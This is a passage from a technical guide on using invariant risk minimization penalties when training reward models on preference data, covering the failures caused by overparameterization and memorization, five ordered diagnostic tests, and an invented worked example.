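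Larger models make the problem worse. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that overparameterization, which often helps pooled training, easily destroys IRM's ability to generalize. They prove that, with two environments, a linear model that uses all the features has a penalized loss of zero once the features outnumber the training examples. Choosing better environments can't prevent this. In their experiments with 50,000 colored digits, IRM's test accuracy fell as the hidden layers widened beyond 160 units, while its training accuracy rose.

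Their remedy is to limit the number of features throughout training. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) say theirs is the first correct finite-sample analysis of this remedy, which is a reason to be cautious about the original theorem supporting it.

Training only a reward model's last layer, which has 4,096 weights, on 40,000 pairs is below Zhou and colleagues' threshold, while fine-tuning the language model itself changes millions of weights. A developer who wants the penalty to keep working should therefore consider training only the last layer or stopping early.

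Yoshida and Slavakis found the same pattern in newer experiments with a larger image network. IRMv1's training penalty was near zero over the last 50 passes through the colored digits, yet their own variants, with higher penalties, did better on the test data. The penalty made little difference on the ordinary image collections PACS and VLCS. Pooled training reached 76.7% on PACS and 57.7% on VLCS, while IRMv1 reached 75.5% and 58.4%.

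Their variants square the gradient of each example before averaging, so on preference data they can penalize a model even when the sources don't differ. Suppose the correct response wins 75% of the time in every source and the model uses only correctness. The penalty is then 0.23. In the variant that adds up the sources' penalties, a model that scores every response zero has a lower penalized loss than this one once λ exceeds about 0.6.

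### What reward models memorize

The best evidence on real preference data comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each user's pairs were in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five.

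For each pair, they averaged the probability that models trained on it gave to the user's choice, then subtracted the same average for models not trained on it. They call the difference *counterfactual memorization*. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the difference is 0.6, and the models trained on the pair have memorized the user's choice without learning a rule that produces it.

The reward models started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and had 22.5 million trainable weights. Validation accuracy was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After the three passes used to measure memorization, it was 63% and 69%. The researchers continued five runs for ten passes and concluded from the loss curves that these models had memorized every pair.

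They then looked for features of the pairs that predict memorization:

- In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to favor the style of well-liked models and had to memorize the pairs in which a less popular model won.
- In Community Alignment, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or topics. The reward models never saw this information directly, so they must have picked it up from the prompts and choices.
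- On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on length and complexity. They memorized the exceptions, including pairs in which a user had preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word.
- The models generalized easily to responses that complied with a request but had to memorize cases where users preferred a refusal.
- When a user strongly preferred one response, the models did much better on that pair after training on it, but hardly better if they hadn't seen it. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory, which would be more useful for close calls.

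The study's results are associations, and five models per pair give a noisy estimate of performance on unseen pairs. A smaller rerun with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions, but the researchers make no claim about models above 10 billion parameters. They also had difficulty replicating the features Movva and colleagues reported, which is another reason to treat any count of cues as rough.

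Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test an invariance penalty, so the consequences for IRM are an inference. The finding on length is the most worrying. A model that memorizes the pairs that the shorter response won has large positive margins on its training pairs, whether the longer or the shorter response won. The penalty on those pairs is then close to zero, but the model still rewards length on new pairs.

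The findings on response models and recruitment suggest that a reward model could also escape the penalty without memorizing pairs. If it can recognize a pair's source from the prompt or the style of the responses, it can learn a separate length bonus for each source. With win rates of 60%, 62% and 64%, it would use bonuses of 0.41, 0.49 and 0.58. Every gradient would be exactly zero, and the loss would be lower than with a single bonus. Held-out pairs from the same sources wouldn't expose this, because the model would recognize their sources too.

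### Five tests, in order

The following procedure combines standard statistical checks with the failures described above. It starts with the cheapest test.

| Test | Usable signal | No signal | Harmful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each source's gradient at the pooled solution, on held-out pairs | Gradients differ, and so do the cue's coefficients | Gradients are all close to zero | Gradients differ because of label noise |
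| 2. Training over a range of λ | The cue's bonus falls relative to the bonus for correctness | Nothing changes, or all bonuses shrink together | The cue's bonus rises relative to correctness |
| 3. The same training with shuffled source labels | The improvement disappears | The improvement remains | Shuffled labels give better results than real ones |
| 4. Leaving out one source at a time | Better than pooled training where the cue is weak or reversed | No difference | Worse than pooled training even there |
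| 5. Pairs in which the cue points to the worse response | Accuracy rises here and holds up elsewhere | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |

The first test should use the version of the pooled model with the lowest held-out loss. An overfitted model is too confident on new pairs, so its gradients can be positive in every source even if the sources are alike. The test corrects for this by multiplying all margins by one number, chosen to make the average gradient zero on half of the held-out pairs. It then computes each source's gradient and standard error on the other half.

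Gradients near zero can mean either that the sources are alike or that the reward model identifies which source each example came from. A logistic regression on a few measured cues, without the prompt, can't easily do this. If its gradients differ between sources but the reward model's don't, the reward model has probably learned a separate rule for each source.

An imagined dialogue in the supplement to *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* suggests training a separate model on each source as another early check. If the models disagree a lot, they may be exploiting spurious cues, and IRM could have an advantage. Two models trained on random halves of one source give a baseline for disagreement due to chance.

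For the second test, the developer could set λ to 0, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, with several random seeds at each value and some runs that apply the penalty from the first step. The developer should track the ratio of the length bonus to the correctness bonus, not the length bonus alone. In the squared-loss example by Kamath and colleagues, reliance on the unreliable feature increased smoothly as λ rose from zero toward infinity. If the ratio rises at moderate values of λ, a larger λ is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

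In the third test, the developer reassigns prompts to sources at random, keeping all pairs with the same prompt together, and trains again with λ and everything else unchanged. The shuffled sources' win rates differ only by chance, so the penalty should have almost no effect. If the length bonus still falls, the cause is something other than differences between the sources, such as noise in the gradient estimates.

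If the source labels carry no information, the run with real labels has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 shuffled runs. With five shuffled runs, the chance is 1 in 6. The first test needs no retraining, so the developer can run thousands of shuffles for it.

Of the five tests, only leaving out a source directly checks for source recognition, but its results are easy to misread. If judges in the omitted source also like long answers, a model that has stopped relying on length should do slightly worse there. Leaving out a source where the cue is weak or reversed is more informative. Omitting any source also weakens the method, which can handle fewer cues when it has fewer sources. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out groups of users or response models when evaluating reward models, which a developer can do without giving up a whole source.

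Accuracy isn't enough for this test because it ignores the size of the margins. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that good accuracy on shifted data doesn't show how invariant the learned features are, so it also compares calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For a reward model, the gradient on the omitted source is a simple measure of calibration.

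The last test is better done with pairs that have a known correct answer, rewritten to pad the wrong response in one version and the right one in another. A model that has switched to preferring short answers would do well on the first version and badly on the second. Existing pairs that the shorter response won are less suitable because, in the earlier example where the correct response was usually longer, a model that used only correctness would do 21 points worse on those pairs than on the rest, even with no length bias. If two models rank 15% of the pairs differently, about 470 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy with 80% power.

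### Two results that look like success

A large λ may only shrink the reward. Suppose the pooled model has bonuses of 1.10 for correctness and 0.49 for length, and the penalized model has 0.11 and 0.049. The length bonus has fallen by 90%, but so has the correctness bonus, so the model ranks every pair exactly as before.

The shrinkage can even seem to fix the language model. In RLHF, dividing the reward by ten has the same effect as making the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times as strong, so the language model changes less and its answers probably lengthen less. A developer should rescale both reward models to the same typical margin before comparing them.

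In the extreme case, the model gives every response the same score. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a measure of invariance that is 0 for perfect invariance and 1 for pooled training. They point out that a representation that always outputs zero also gets a 0. Yoshida and Slavakis make the same point about random predictions.

A test set with a reversed cue can hide such a collapse. With 10,000 colored digits, adding strong weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, raised the test accuracy of Lin and colleagues' IRMv1 network from 21.8% to 50.4%. But training accuracy fell from 95.2% to 50.5%, so the network was performing at chance.

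The other way to get a misleading success is to choose λ on data that resemble the test set. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings on pairs where the longer response is worse, keeps the best, and reports its accuracy on those same pairs. If λ has no effect but accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above average. Repeating the chosen setting with new seeds removes the advantage of having picked the best run.

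The comparison is also unfair unless the pooled model is tuned with the same pairs. A developer can use them to choose its weight decay, the number of training passes and the weight of each source. Yoshida and Slavakis cite a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz as evidence that IRM methods often fail to beat well-tuned pooled training.

Choosing λ on ordinary held-out pairs will usually give a value of zero, because the cue helps on those pairs. A compromise is to leave out one dataset for choosing λ and another for the final test, but with four datasets this leaves only two for training, which is enough for a single cue.

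### Reading an invented set of results

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer has four sources, A to D. After rescaling, the pooled model's held-out gradients are +0.012, +0.010, −0.003 and −0.019, each with a standard error of 0.004. Training then gives these results:

| Training | Ordinary held-out pairs | Typical margin | Length bonus divided by correctness bonus | Longer response is worse | Longer response is better |
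|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 71% | 1.8 | 0.45 | 54% | 84% |
| λ = 1,000 | 70% | 1.2 | 0.33 | 60% | 79% |
| λ = 1,000, shuffled sources (average of five runs) | 70% | 1.2 | 0.34 | 59% | 80% |
| λ = 100,000 | 52% | 0.05 | too noisy to measure | 51% | 52% |

The gradients are strong evidence that the sources differ. But in separate regressions for each source, all the coefficients are largest in D and smallest in A, by roughly the same factor. This suggests that D's judges are more careful, not that they value length differently, so the first test already points to a harmful signal.

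At λ = 1,000, accuracy rises by 6 points on the pairs where length misleads, but it also rises by 5 points in the shuffled runs. Those runs range from 57% to 61%, and the result with real labels is well within that range, so the penalty can produce a similar gain without any information about the sources. With real labels, accuracy on ordinary pairs falls by 1 point, and the length bonus shrinks relative to correctness. At λ = 100,000, the model is close to guessing on every kind of pair.

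When the developer leaves out one source at a time, the penalized model is 1 point worse than the pooled model on A, B and C, and 3 points worse on D, so the developer should drop the penalty. The improvement in the shuffled runs may still be real, and stronger weight decay or fewer passes in pooled training might reproduce it with less compute. If the shuffled runs had stayed near 54%, and only the length coefficient had varied between sources, the 60% result would have been good evidence that the penalty worked.
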